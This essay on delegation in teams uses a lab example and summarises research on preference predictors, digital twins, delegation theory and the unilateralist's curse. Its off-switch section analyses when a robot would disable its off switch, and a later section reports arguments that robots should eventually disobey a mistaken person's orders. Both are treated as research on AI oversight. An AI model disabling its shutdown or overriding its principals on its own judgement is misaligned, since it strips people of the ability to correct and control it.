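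Experienced surrogates mostly want a program to predict the patient's preferences, but not to take over their authority to decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea. A common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. Some feared that hospitals would use the programs to deny expensive care. The five who would not use one said they decided by the patient's best interests, so a better prediction of the patient's wishes would not help them. Earlier research had found strong support for the programs among patients.

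Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people say in an advance directive whether they would rather have a surrogate or the program decide. This seems the best answer for anyone who fills one in, because the authority to decide then comes from the patient, whether or not the forecast is right. It doesn't settle what to do for everyone else. Ana could make the same kind of choice when she delegates to Ben. She might want him to do what she would have done, or she might want him to use his own judgement. If she wants his judgement, even a perfect prediction of her choice wouldn't give her that.

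### Language models that imitate one person

A digital twin is a language model that uses detailed information about a person to answer questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a language model used the transcripts to predict their answers to a general survey. In the original results, the model's accuracy was 85 per cent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later.

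A ratio like this can make a modest gain look large. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore compared twins with several simpler predictors. To create each twin, they gave GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The same people and their twins then answered the questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

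They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scored 0.833. They also measured correlation, which shows whether the twins of people who gave high answers gave high answers too.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
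| None, with the model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Once the model had 14 facts such as age, income and party, adding the hundreds of other answers did not significantly improve accuracy, but it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but only the twins' predictions show which person feels less in control. Similarly, Ben might know that Ana is more cautious than the technician and still misjudge how much risk she would accept tonight.

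The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin was closer to the same model with no personal information than to the person it was imitating. Other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, were at most modestly accurate.

In the 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues report better results for twins built with Claude Opus 5.5. They tested whether twins based on interviews and surveys were more accurate than twins based on a short list of demographic facts. The ceiling for accuracy was how closely each person matched their own answers two weeks later.

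| Task | Demographic facts only | Interview and surveys | The person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| General survey, correct answers | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality, average error on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Economic games, average error on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

On the survey, the richer twins matched people's answers 92 per cent as well as people matched their own. The demographic twins already reached 76 per cent, so interviews and surveys closed about 65 per cent of the remaining gap. The richer twins also agreed with the real person more often than with a generic simulation (73 per cent of the time against 64 per cent), the opposite of what Peng and colleagues found.

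In the games, where people made choices with real money, the extra information did not help. No twin did measurably better than predicting the sample's average choice for everyone, which would give an error of 0.28. The twins chose too much like people who only want to maximise their earnings. Peng and colleagues noticed a similar fault in their twins, which tended to show perfect knowledge where people made mistakes.

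Other recent work is closer to Peng and colleagues' result. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer personality questionnaires for people whose writing they had read. In many set-ups, the models stayed close to the population average or to their own default answers. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, and only for some traits. The paper warns that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured anyone in particular. Suppose that on a scale of 1 to 5, eight people out of ten score 3, one scores 1 and one scores 5. A model that answers 3 for everybody is off by only 0.4 on average, but it doesn't distinguish between any of them and is off by 2 for the two unusual people.

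### How the domain, the data and the baseline change the result

The two large studies of twins differ in their models, questions and scoring, so no single cause explains why one found so much more benefit from personal data. The type of question probably explains part of the difference. Park and colleagues found that surveys helped most in predicting attitudes, which other surveys also measure, while interviews helped more with work, religion and class. Peng and colleagues deliberately included new tasks unlike anything covered by the twins' data. Their correlations were higher for questions about reasoning, technology and social behaviour, and lower for politics and for questions where people might want to give a respectable answer.

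The kind of data matters more than the amount. When Park and colleagues removed 80 per cent of each interview at random, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The full interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Training a smaller model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions raised accuracy to 75.2 per cent, more than the larger model achieved without such training. The training also reduced error in the games, but mostly because the model gave nearly everyone the same answer.

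Accuracy can also depend on whom the model is imitating. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. When Park and colleagues used interviews and surveys together, the gaps in accuracy by education and income were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency, but the gap by religious attendance grew.

The officers' study and the economic games are closer to Ben's job than the surveys are, because he has to choose an action in a new situation rather than state an opinion. Asking Ana what she values may teach him less than asking what she would do with a high control reading and one day left on the booking. He can test himself by writing down, before she answers, what he predicts she would do, what he would do and what most people in the laboratory would do. When her answer differs from the last two, the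 accuracy of his prediction shows how well he knows her.

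## When is it better to let a collaborator decide?

Ana sometimes wants Ben to choose differently than she would have. On the plane, she knows only that one batch in five is contaminated, so she would run tonight's batch and expect 4 points. Ben can look at the control first. If he runs a batch only when the control reads normal, he runs 64 clean and 2 contaminated batches out of 100 and postpones the rest, for an average of 6 points per batch. The two extra points come from the nights when he postpones a batch that Ana would have run.

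### Same values, different beliefs

In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues ask when someone should want to give another person power of attorney over her decisions. They define a decision problem as a finite set of options, each with a definite payoff in every possible state of the world. The delegator can pick an option using her own probabilities, or let the delegate pick one using his. She values his judgement if, in every decision problem, she expects his choice to do at least as well as any option she could pick herself.

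She totally trusts him if, for any quantity X and any number t,

E[X | the delegate expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

where E is her own expectation. For example, if Ana learned that Ben expects a batch to yield at least 4 grams, she would expect at least 4 grams too. She need not expect exactly what he expects. Dorst and colleagues prove that a delegator values a delegate's judgement if and only if she totally trusts him.

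One half of the theorem is easy to see if Ben knows what his own opinions are. He always expects his choice to do at least as well as Ana's favourite option, since otherwise he would pick her favourite. If she totally trusts him, she must also expect the payoff of his choice minus that of her favourite to be at least zero, so she can safely let him choose.

For the other half, suppose Ben's estimates are always whole numbers, and that when he expects a run to earn at least 4 points, Ana would expect only 3. If the choice is between the run and a sure 3.9 points, Ben will choose the run whenever he expects at least 4. Ana thinks he is then giving up 3.9 points for 3, so she would rather take the sure points every time. Therefore, if Ana does not fully trust Ben's estimates, there is some decision she should make herself.

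Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, illustrate the theorem with two states, a and b, which the delegator thinks equally likely. The delegate gives the true state a probability of 80 per cent if it is a and 90 per cent if it is b. One of them has to bet on a state, winning 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. The delegator expects 0 points from either bet. The delegate always thinks the true state more likely and bets on it, so she expects 1 point from delegating even though he is unsure. Dorst and colleagues give the opposite case, a delegate who always gives the true state a probability of only 20 per cent and so loses every bet.

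Total trust has to cover a delegate's estimates of quantities, such as the payoff of a gamble, as well as his answers to yes-or-no questions. In another example from Dorst and colleagues, the delegator trusts the delegate's probability for every proposition, even conditional on other propositions. The decision is whether to take a gamble that pays 29, −3 or −13 points, depending on which of three states is true. The delegate expects to gain between 0.3 and 6.9 points in every state, so he always takes it, but the delegator expects to lose 0.26 points.

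Ana would totally trust Ben if he started from the same probabilities as she did, reasoned correctly and knew everything she knew. She would then adopt any estimate of his that she learned. Radner's definition of a team guarantees that they start from the same probabilities. But team members usually each know something the others don't, so even if they share every goal, there may be decisions they should not hand over to each other.

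### Trusting someone with one kind of decision

Most people want to delegate only some of their decisions. Herrmann and colleagues use an example about rain to show how much less this requires than delegating all of them. The delegator thinks rain is 50 per cent likely. Her delegate will say either 60 or 40 per cent, but she considers him so underconfident that she will be certain of rain if he says 60 and certain of dry weather if he says 40.

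She is about to be offered a ticket that pays 1 point if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. If the price is below 0.4, the delegate will buy whatever his forecast is, and so would she. If it is above 0.6, neither would buy. Between 0.4 and 0.6, he buys only when it is going to rain. At a price of 0.5, his decisions earn 0.25 points on average, while she would expect to earn nothing by deciding alone. She should therefore let him decide whatever the price, even though she disagrees with both of his forecasts.

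The disagreement matters if the terms change. Suppose a ticket is offered at a price of 0.9 and is valid only when the delegate's forecast is 60 per cent. He would refuse it, but she would accept and expect to gain 0.05 points, because she knows that a valid ticket always pays. She can trust him with bets on rain alone, but not with bets that also depend on his own forecast.

Dorst and colleagues define trust about a single question as they define total trust, but limit it to quantities that depend on the question's answer. They conjecture that this limited trust is equivalent to wanting the delegate to make every decision that depends only on that question. So far they have proved only that wanting the delegate to make those decisions implies this limited trust.

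### When the delegate wants something slightly different

If values differ, hardly anyone qualifies for universal delegation, the delegation of every possible decision. Herrmann and colleagues prove that whenever the delegator would strictly prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the delegate believes and wants, he must prefer it too. If they ranked even two actions differently, letting him choose between just those two would be a mistake. The proof assumes a wide range of possible actions and a delegate who is certain of his own beliefs and values.

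A difference in values may not affect a particular decision. Suppose again that Ben counts a spoiled run as a loss of 60, while Ana counts it as 20. She would run any batch whose chance of contamination is below 33 per cent, and he would run it only below 14 per cent. They disagree only about batches in between, so how much his caution matters depends on how often the evidence puts a batch in that range.

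A weaker control than usual might read high for only 30 per cent of contaminated batches and 10 per cent of clean ones. The table shows the average result by Ana's payoffs.

| Control | Ana decides without it | Ben decides with Ana's values | Ben decides with his own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Weaker | 4 | 4.4 | 0 |

With the usual control, the chance of contamination is 3 per cent after a normal reading and 53 per cent after a high one, so Ben makes the same choices with either set of values. With the weaker control, the chance is still 16 per cent after a normal reading. Ana would run the batch at that risk, but Ben postpones it, as he does after a high reading. Delegating can therefore leave Ana worse off even when the test is moderately useful.

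*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves that more information can make a delegate's decisions worse for the delegator. Suppose only one batch in ten is contaminated. Without a test, Ana and the cautious Ben would both run every batch, for an average of 7 points by Ana's count. Then Ben gets a test that reads high for 60 per cent of contaminated batches and 30 per cent of clean ones. A batch that reads high has an 18 per cent chance of contamination, so Ben postpones it, though Ana would still run it. Her average falls to 5.5. The paper also proves that a better-informed delegate never hurts a delegator who chooses optimally whether to delegate, and here Ana can avoid the loss by taking the decision back.

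To do so, she has to know how much Ben's values differ from hers, and she may not be able to work that out exactly from his past choices. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a delegator who knows the direction of the delegate's bias but only an upper limit on its size. Her best rule for the worst case is the one she would use if the bias were at that limit.

### Accuracy and reach

Herrmann and colleagues weigh misalignment against the delegate's accuracy. In one of their examples, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 points, each equally likely. The delegator would always open it and earn 2 points on average. Before deciding whether to open it, the delegate looks into another box, which rules out one of the three amounts. If he shared the delegator's values, his choices would earn her 2.33 points on average.

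But he is equally likely to value opening the box at 4 points more than she does or 3 points less. With the extra 4, he always opens it, so his information is wasted and she gets 2. With 3 points less, he opens it only if he has ruled out the −5, and she gets 1.83. Her average is then 1.92, so she should narrowly prefer to decide for herself. (The score that Herrmann and colleagues print for the delegate leaves out two of the twelve cases, but their conclusion is the same.)

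Reach is the range of decisions and options open to someone. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, two people have the same beliefs and values, but the delegate has access to five boxes and the delegator to only three. If each person faces one of their own boxes at random, the delegator averages 0.67 points and the delegate 1.9. The delegator could give the delegate 1 point every time and still gain. They add that she could even gain from a delegate who works against her, if the worst of his options is better for her than the best of her own.

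From the plane, Ana can only tell Ben to run the batch or postpone it. Ben can also repeat the control, ask the neighbouring laboratory to swap slots, or run a different batch. These extra options are one reason to let him decide, but they also let him do harm that Ana could not, such as promising away next week's slot.

### The right to decide, and the effort to find out

So far we have treated what each person knows as fixed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) considers how the right to decide affects the effort people put into learning. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who knows nothing about a project will usually approve whatever her better-informed subordinate proposes, so she has formal authority and he has real authority.

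In their model, the manager discovers her best project with probability E, and the subordinate discovers his favourite with probability e. Her best project is worth B to her, and his favourite is worth αB on average, so α measures how closely his choice serves her. Before they subtract the cost of her effort, she expects

EB + (1 − E)eαB if she keeps the right to decide

eαB + (1 − e)EB if she gives it to him

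The right to decide matters only when both are informed and want different projects, so if their efforts stay the same, she loses E × e × (1 − α) × B by giving it up.

Suppose Ana already knows the best method for 3 experiments in 10, the best method is worth 10 points, and Ben finds his own favourite for 6 in 10. If α is 0.9, Ana earns 6.78 points by keeping the right to decide and 6.6 by giving it to Ben. But Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate works harder to find a good project when nobody can overrule him. If Ben's extra effort finds him a method for 7 experiments in 10, Ana earns 7.2 points by delegating, which is more than she earns by keeping the right. If α is 0.5, she earns 5.1 points by keeping the right and 4.4 by delegating, even with Ben's extra effort.

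When goals are strictly shared, neither this argument for delegation nor the argument against it applies. Ana and Ben would choose the same method, so he loses nothing if she overrules him, and in the model both put in the same effort whoever has the right to decide. The model leaves out pride in one's own work and irritation at having to ask for permission, either of which could still affect a real collaborator.

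Consistent with the model, Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen (2013) report in *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms* that similarity of preferences, measured indirectly through trust, helps to explain how much firms delegate. They also find large gaps between the theory and the evidence.

### Asking for advice instead

Ana could also ask Ben what he knows and then decide for herself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a delegator does better by letting a better-informed agent decide than by asking for his information, as long as their preferences don't differ too much relative to her uncertainty. A small difference in preferences can spoil the agent's advice more than it would spoil his decision.

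Suppose the right setting for a furnace is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, only Ben can tell where, and the laboratory's loss is the square of any error. Ana wants the right setting, but Ben prefers one that is 1 point higher. If Ben decides, the setting is always 1 point too high and the loss is 1. If Ana asks him for the right setting and trusts his answer, he will add 1 to it. If she allows for this, he has a reason to add more, so she can't trust an exact figure from him.

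Ben can credibly tell Ana only whether the right setting is below or above 3. She then chooses 1.5 or 6.5, the middle of the range he indicated. If the right setting is exactly 3, Ben would like 4, which is equally far from both of her choices, so he has no reason to lie on either side of 3. Ana loses 3.08 on average, about three times as much as if she had let him decide. With no advice, she would set the furnace at 5 and lose 8.33 on average. Letting Ben decide is better than deciding without advice unless his preferred setting is more than about 2.9 points above hers.

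Dessein finds that keeping a veto as a safeguard typically makes a delegator like Ana worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

These results depend on what else the delegator can control. *Informational control and organizational design* finds that advice can beat delegation, even when preferences are close, if the delegator can limit how precisely the expert sees the facts. Suppose Ben's gauge shows only which quarter of the scale contains the right setting. Naming a different quarter would now move Ana's choice further from what he wants, so he reports honestly, and she loses only 0.52. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) describes a case where the delegator can pick an agent whose starting beliefs suit her, and advice then does exactly as well as delegation.

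If Ana and Ben want the same furnace setting, Ben can tell Ana the exact figure and she will believe him. They can then choose between advice and delegation based on which takes less time and which loses less detail.

### What Ana knows and Ben doesn't

Ana may also know something that affects the decision. Suppose one batch in five uses an old lot of reagent, and only Ana knows which ones. The old lot makes the control read slightly high even when the batch is clean. With the new lot, every clean batch reads normal. As before, one batch in five is contaminated, and contaminated batches are equally likely to read slightly high or very high with either lot.

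| Who decides | Points per batch |
|---|---|
| Ana, without the control reading | 4 |
| Ben, without knowing the lot | 6.4 |
| Ana when the lot is old, Ben when it is new | 7.2 |
| Ben, after Ana tells him the lot | 7.6 |

If Ben doesn't know the lot, 38 per cent of the batches that read slightly high are contaminated, so he postpones them all. If he knows that the lot is old, only 11 per cent are, and he runs them. Ana could keep the decision when the lot is old and always run the batch, but she would miss the very high readings that Ben can see. Telling him the lot earns 0.4 points more per batch than keeping those decisions. She should keep them only if writing and reading the message would lose more than 0.4 points per batch.

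Whoever decides needs both facts, so it makes sense to pass on the one that is easier to explain. Ana can name the lot in three words. If she relied on years of practice to tell a harmless reading from a bad one, Ben might do better to send her a photograph and let her decide. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, points out that leaving a decision to a better judge can produce a worse decision if there is too much context to pass on, or if the right answer is too detailed to send back. In the extreme case, someone does what they imagine the other person would say, perhaps because of an article they once read.

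### Knowing which decisions to hand over

Ana also has to know where her judgement is weak. Say she judges 100 photographs of control readings and gets 80 right, while an AI program gets 85. She is right about 57 of the 60 easy photographs but only 23 of the 40 hard ones, and the program does equally well on both kinds. If she passes it the hard ones, together they get 91 right. If she can't tell which are hard and passes on 40 at random, they get 82 right on average, fewer than the 85 the program would get right alone.

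In experiments by Fügener and colleagues, in which people and AI delegated to each other, people delegated poorly partly because they misjudged their own limits. Someone who doesn't notice her mistakes tends to keep the cases she should pass on, even if she is glad of the help. Ana could check whether she has this problem by judging photographs whose answers are already known and recording how sure she feels about each. If she is wrong as often when she feels sure as when she feels doubtful, she should let the program decide which photographs to send to her, provided that its confidence is a better guide to its own errors.

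### Believing someone and doing what they decide

A person can let a collaborator decide without sharing all of the collaborator's beliefs. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a forecaster who sometimes says that rain is 75 per cent likely, and a listener who would then put the chance at 70 per cent. Before hearing the forecast, the listener would still rather let the forecaster choose whether to take a bet on rain, whatever the stakes.

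Ana can do better still by hearing Ben's forecast and then choosing for herself. Suppose a bet wins 27 points if it rains and loses 73 if it doesn't. Ben thinks the chance of rain is 75 per cent, so he expects to gain 2 points and accepts. Ana hears his forecast but puts the chance at 70 per cent, so she expects to lose 3 points and refuses. She may therefore want Ben's estimate more than his choice if she can hear from him before the decision, but she should let him choose if she is out of reach.

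People also carry out decisions they disagree with. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes deferring to someone because they probably know better from deferring to their authority, which means going along with their view because one has agreed to or is expected to. Someone helping a friend cook may cut the carrots the friend's way while still thinking another way is better. Large projects depend on this second kind of deference because it lets people follow one plan without all being convinced of it.

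Suppose Ana lands early and tells Ben to run the batch, although he thinks it is probably contaminated. Cotton-Barratt recommends that Ben tell her he thinks so, even if he does what she asks. She may know about the old reagent, or she may change her mind when she hears about the high control.

If Ben runs the batch and writes "batch fine" in the log, the technician will think that two people judged it clean, when only Ana did. A third colleague who trusts the technician may then think that three people did. Cotton-Barratt warns that people can come to believe what they had only agreed to act on, and that long chains of deference hide how many people reached a view independently. If Ben instead wrote that he expected bad data, he could also use tomorrow's results to check whether he reads the controls correctly.

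## When should a member act alone, and when ask first?

Ben can act alone on the other laboratory's offer to swap slots, or he can wait until Ana lands and ask her. Suppose the swap gains Ben's laboratory 2 points if Ana's samples will keep until the later slot and loses it 1 point if they won't, while turning the offer down changes nothing. Only Ana knows whether the samples will keep, and Ben thinks it equally likely that they will or won't.

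If Ben accepts at once, the laboratory gains an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points. If he waits for Ana to land and does as she says, he accepts only good swaps, and the average is 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. Asking is better by an average of half a point because it avoids the losses from bad swaps.

But waiting may lose something too, and Ana may be wrong about her samples. Let c be the points lost through delay and e the chance that her answer is wrong. Ben then accepts a good swap with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so asking is worth

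0.5 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × 1 × e − c = 1 − 1.5e − c

Ben should ask if this is more than 0.5. If Ana is never wrong, asking is better as long as the delay loses less than 0.5 points. If she is wrong one time in ten, the limit falls to 0.35 points. If she is wrong more than one time in three, he does better by accepting at once, even if waiting loses nothing.

The more confident Ben is, the less he gains by asking. If he is 90 per cent sure that the samples will keep, accepting at once is worth 1.7 points and asking is worth at most 1.8. Ana's answer is then worth following only if she is right at least about 95 per cent of the time, even if she answers immediately.

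Ben may also be able to act first and ask afterwards. Suppose he can accept the swap tonight and cancel it in the morning at a loss of 0.2 points. If Ana is never wrong, he gains 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 points on average, which is better than waiting if the delay would lose more than 0.1 points.

### The off-switch game

A similar calculation can show when an AI system has reason to let a person turn it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which scores zero. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. If the action goes ahead, the robot and the person both receive its value to the person, which only she knows, so this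 is a small assistance game.

A rational person lets the robot go ahead whenever the action is good for her and stops it whenever the action is bad. By waiting, the robot therefore gets the benefit of good actions and avoids the harm of bad ones. Its incentive to wait is the smaller of two amounts:

probability that the action is good × average gain if it is good

probability that the action is bad × average loss if it is bad

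With Ben's numbers, waiting gains 1 point compared with doing nothing and 0.5 compared with acting at once. The incentive to wait is the smaller figure, 0.5, because the robot would otherwise choose the better of those two options. Neither gain can be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational person's decision, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either way. They compare this to a standard theorem about the value of information, that a decision-maker never expects to lose by getting free information before choosing.

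The robot has this incentive only if it treats the person's decision as evidence. If it thinks she presses the switch half the time, whatever the action is worth, it expects 0.25 points from waiting and 0.5 from acting, so it would rather disable the switch. A robot that is already certain the action is good also has nothing to learn from her, and it loses by waiting if she might stop it by mistake.

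Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler would use an off switch badly, so the car shouldn't offer one. For less extreme cases, they assume that people are more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. Under that assumption, a robot has the most reason to wait for the person's decision when it is very uncertain and the person rarely makes mistakes.

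*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a person who communicates her preferences to the robot but reasons imperfectly. The robot leaves its switch working only if it is uncertain what she wants. Uncertainty may not be enough, though. Ben is about as uncertain as he can be about the swap, but if Ana were wrong 40 per cent of the time, he would earn 0.4 points by following her answer and 0.5 by ignoring it.

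### Following orders from someone who makes mistakes

Once Ben has asked Ana, he can treat her answer as evidence and decide for himself. For a single swap, this differs little from doing what she says. If she is wrong one time in five and tells him to refuse, the chance that the swap is good falls to 20 per cent. Accepting would then lose 0.4 points on average, so he should refuse.

Ben can gain more if Ana gives him many orders. Suppose she always wants the same method for a certain kind of sample, either the careful one or the quick one. Ben starts with no idea which, and she absent-mindedly names the wrong one 20 per cent of the time. If he follows every order, he uses the right method on 80 per cent of jobs. If he instead follows the majority of her first three orders on the third job, he is right about 90 per cent of the time. After dozens of orders, following the majority will almost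 always be right, but he has to disobey her whenever she names the other method.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). A robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders and does what is best according to its average estimate never does worse on average than one that follows every order. The best robot follows every order if and only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by using its own judgement, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants, because each order gives it less information.

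The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what the person might care about. Suppose Ana has told Ben to use the careful method nine times, and then tells him to use the quick one because this sample decays within an hour. If Ben doesn't know that samples can decay, he will think she has made another slip, use the careful method, and ruin the sample.

In Milli and colleagues' analysis, a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less often than it should, and can do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model includes irrelevant considerations is more obedient, and still does better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest erring toward models that are too complex rather than too simple.

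They also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model of a person's preferences is missing something. Suppose the robot estimates those preferences by picking the ones that would make the person's orders so far most likely. It can then be expected to follow almost any first order, because some preference will nearly always make that order sensible. If it is about to disobey a first order, its model has probably left something out, and it should obey. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

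### When each knows something the other doesn't

The person in the off-switch game knows everything that matters to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. In its example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores zero.

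| Her computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks whether to run the code, but can't tell her which code it has. If she has version 1.0, she refuses, because running the code would lose 1 point on average. If she has version 2.0, she agrees, because it would gain 2. Together they earn an average of 1 point.

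They do better if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code. Their average rises to 1.75 points, because a person with version 1.0 gets the 3 points that she would otherwise have refused. This is the best they can do in this game, so an assistant can have good reason not to ask even if it shares the person's goal and she never makes a mistake.

If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would run it only when it matched her computer, and they would earn 2 points. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if either party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make every decision. The same is true if one of them already knows everything the other does. The better-informed party should then decide, even if neither knows the full situation.

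In between, giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make it best for the assistant to ask less often. So can adding a limited channel for messages. People who want an AI system to ask more often therefore can't assume that withholding information from it will work. Still, more information or communication never lowers the payoff that the human and assistant can reach with the best plan.

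Garber and colleagues assume that asking carries no penalty and that both parties know the payoffs and the odds. They credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the original off-switch results also require feedback to carry no penalty. Mistaken payoffs matter more when the assistant doesn't ask, because the person can't correct the mistake. Suppose version 1.0 code would actually lose 9 points on a version 2.0 computer because it damages other files. The plan that seemed best would then lose 0.25 points on average. If the assistant always asked, a person who knew the true payoffs would refuse every time and lose nothing.

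### When any one member can act

Now suppose the other laboratory sends its offer to all five members of Ana and Ben's group, and the first person to accept commits everyone. The swap's true value is −1. Each member estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and accepts if the estimate is above zero.

A single member would accept this swap 16 per cent of the time. All five turn it down 0.84⁵, or 42 per cent, of the time, so at least one accepts it 58 per cent of the time. The rate rises even though each member judges no worse than before, because the most optimistic of the five now decides for everyone.

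*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) named this problem and showed that it arises even if everyone acts purely for the common good. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less. An entry on the EA Forum, a website about effective altruism, lists possible examples, including a scientist who leaks information about weapons technology and a country that tries to cool the climate on its own.

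A group in which any member can act alone also rarely misses a good opportunity. If the swap were worth +1, a single member would accept it 84 per cent of the time, and at least one of five members would accept it almost every time. The table compares several rules for a group that gets equal numbers of offers worth +1 and −1.

| Rule | Accepts a bad swap | Accepts a good swap | Average points per offer |
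|---|---|---|---|
| One member decides for everyone | 16% | 84% | 0.34 |
| Any member can accept | 58% | Almost 100% | 0.21 |
| Any member can accept, but only with an estimate above 1.14 | 8% | 95% | 0.43 |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% | 0.47 |
| All five must agree | Almost 0% | 42% | 0.21 |
| The group averages its estimates | 1% | 99% | 0.49 |

The group can therefore avoid most of the damage without a meeting if everyone is more cautious. Ben's acceptance makes a difference only if the other four would have refused, and if they would all have refused, the swap is probably bad. He should allow for this before he accepts, even though he doesn't know what they think. The best cut-off for all five to use is 1.14, and with it the group does better than a single member deciding alone.

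*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, makes the related objection that the curse affects only agents who don't allow for their own fallibility, rather than any group of agents. But Ben can't lift the curse by himself. If the other four keep accepting whenever their estimate is above zero, the most he can do is raise the group's average from 0.21 to 0.25 points, by accepting only when his own estimate is above about 3.3. The members have to adopt the cut-off together and know roughly how many of them could act and how large their errors are.

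### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages members from acting on their own. According to the EA Forum entry, a group can follow it by setting up a procedure for deciding together, discussing an action before anyone takes it, or adopting a norm that members defer to what the others believe or do.

Averaging the members' estimates is the best rule in the table because it uses how strongly each member feels as well as which side they are on. Requiring everyone to agree does as badly as letting anyone accept, because the most pessimistic member decides, which blocks 58 per cent of the good swaps.

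The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without the consent of society at large. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a fair objection to a general habit of conformity, although people may remember dissenters who were right better than those whose mistakes had no consequences.

Deferring is most likely to stop a member from acting on a correct judgement when that member has information the others lack. Suppose Ben has just tested Ana's samples and found they will keep for a week, while the other four are guessing that they won't. If he simply defers, the group decides without the only good evidence it has. He should tell them about the test before they decide. If he can't reach them in time, he has to weigh what he knows against what they might know, and he should be more willing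 to accept a swap he can cancel than one he can't.

The calculation also assumes that the members make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same faulty temperature log, they would tend to be wrong together. If they always made the same mistakes, a group of five would accept a bad swap only 16 per cent of the time, the same as one member, but voting or averaging wouldn't reduce that figure.

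### One approval or two?

Ana and Ben can also decide in advance how many approvals an action needs. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two kinds of organisation whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if either of two people approves it, while in a hierarchy both must approve it.

Suppose Ana and Ben each approve 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones, and make their mistakes independently.

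| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 80% | 30% |
| Either approves | 96% | 51% |
| Both approve | 64% | 9% |

The two-person rules give different results only when Ana and Ben disagree. They disagree about 32 per cent of good projects and 42 per cent of bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common, requiring both approvals gives up 32 good projects for every 42 bad ones it stops. Requiring both is worthwhile if a bad project loses more than 32/42, or about 0.76, of what a good one gains.

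In both columns, a single judge's approval rate is exactly halfway between the rates under the two-person rules. So a single judge is never better than both of those rules, unless getting a second opinion takes too much time.

The answer changes if most projects are good. Suppose these figures apply to Ana's batches, of which four in five are clean. Running a clean batch gains 10 points and running a contaminated one loses 20. If either person can approve a run, the laboratory averages 0.8 × 0.96 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.51 × 20 = 5.64 points per batch. If both have to approve, it averages only 4.76, because requiring the second approval mostly stops clean batches. With four good projects in five, requiring both approvals is better only if a bad project loses more than about three times what a good one gains.

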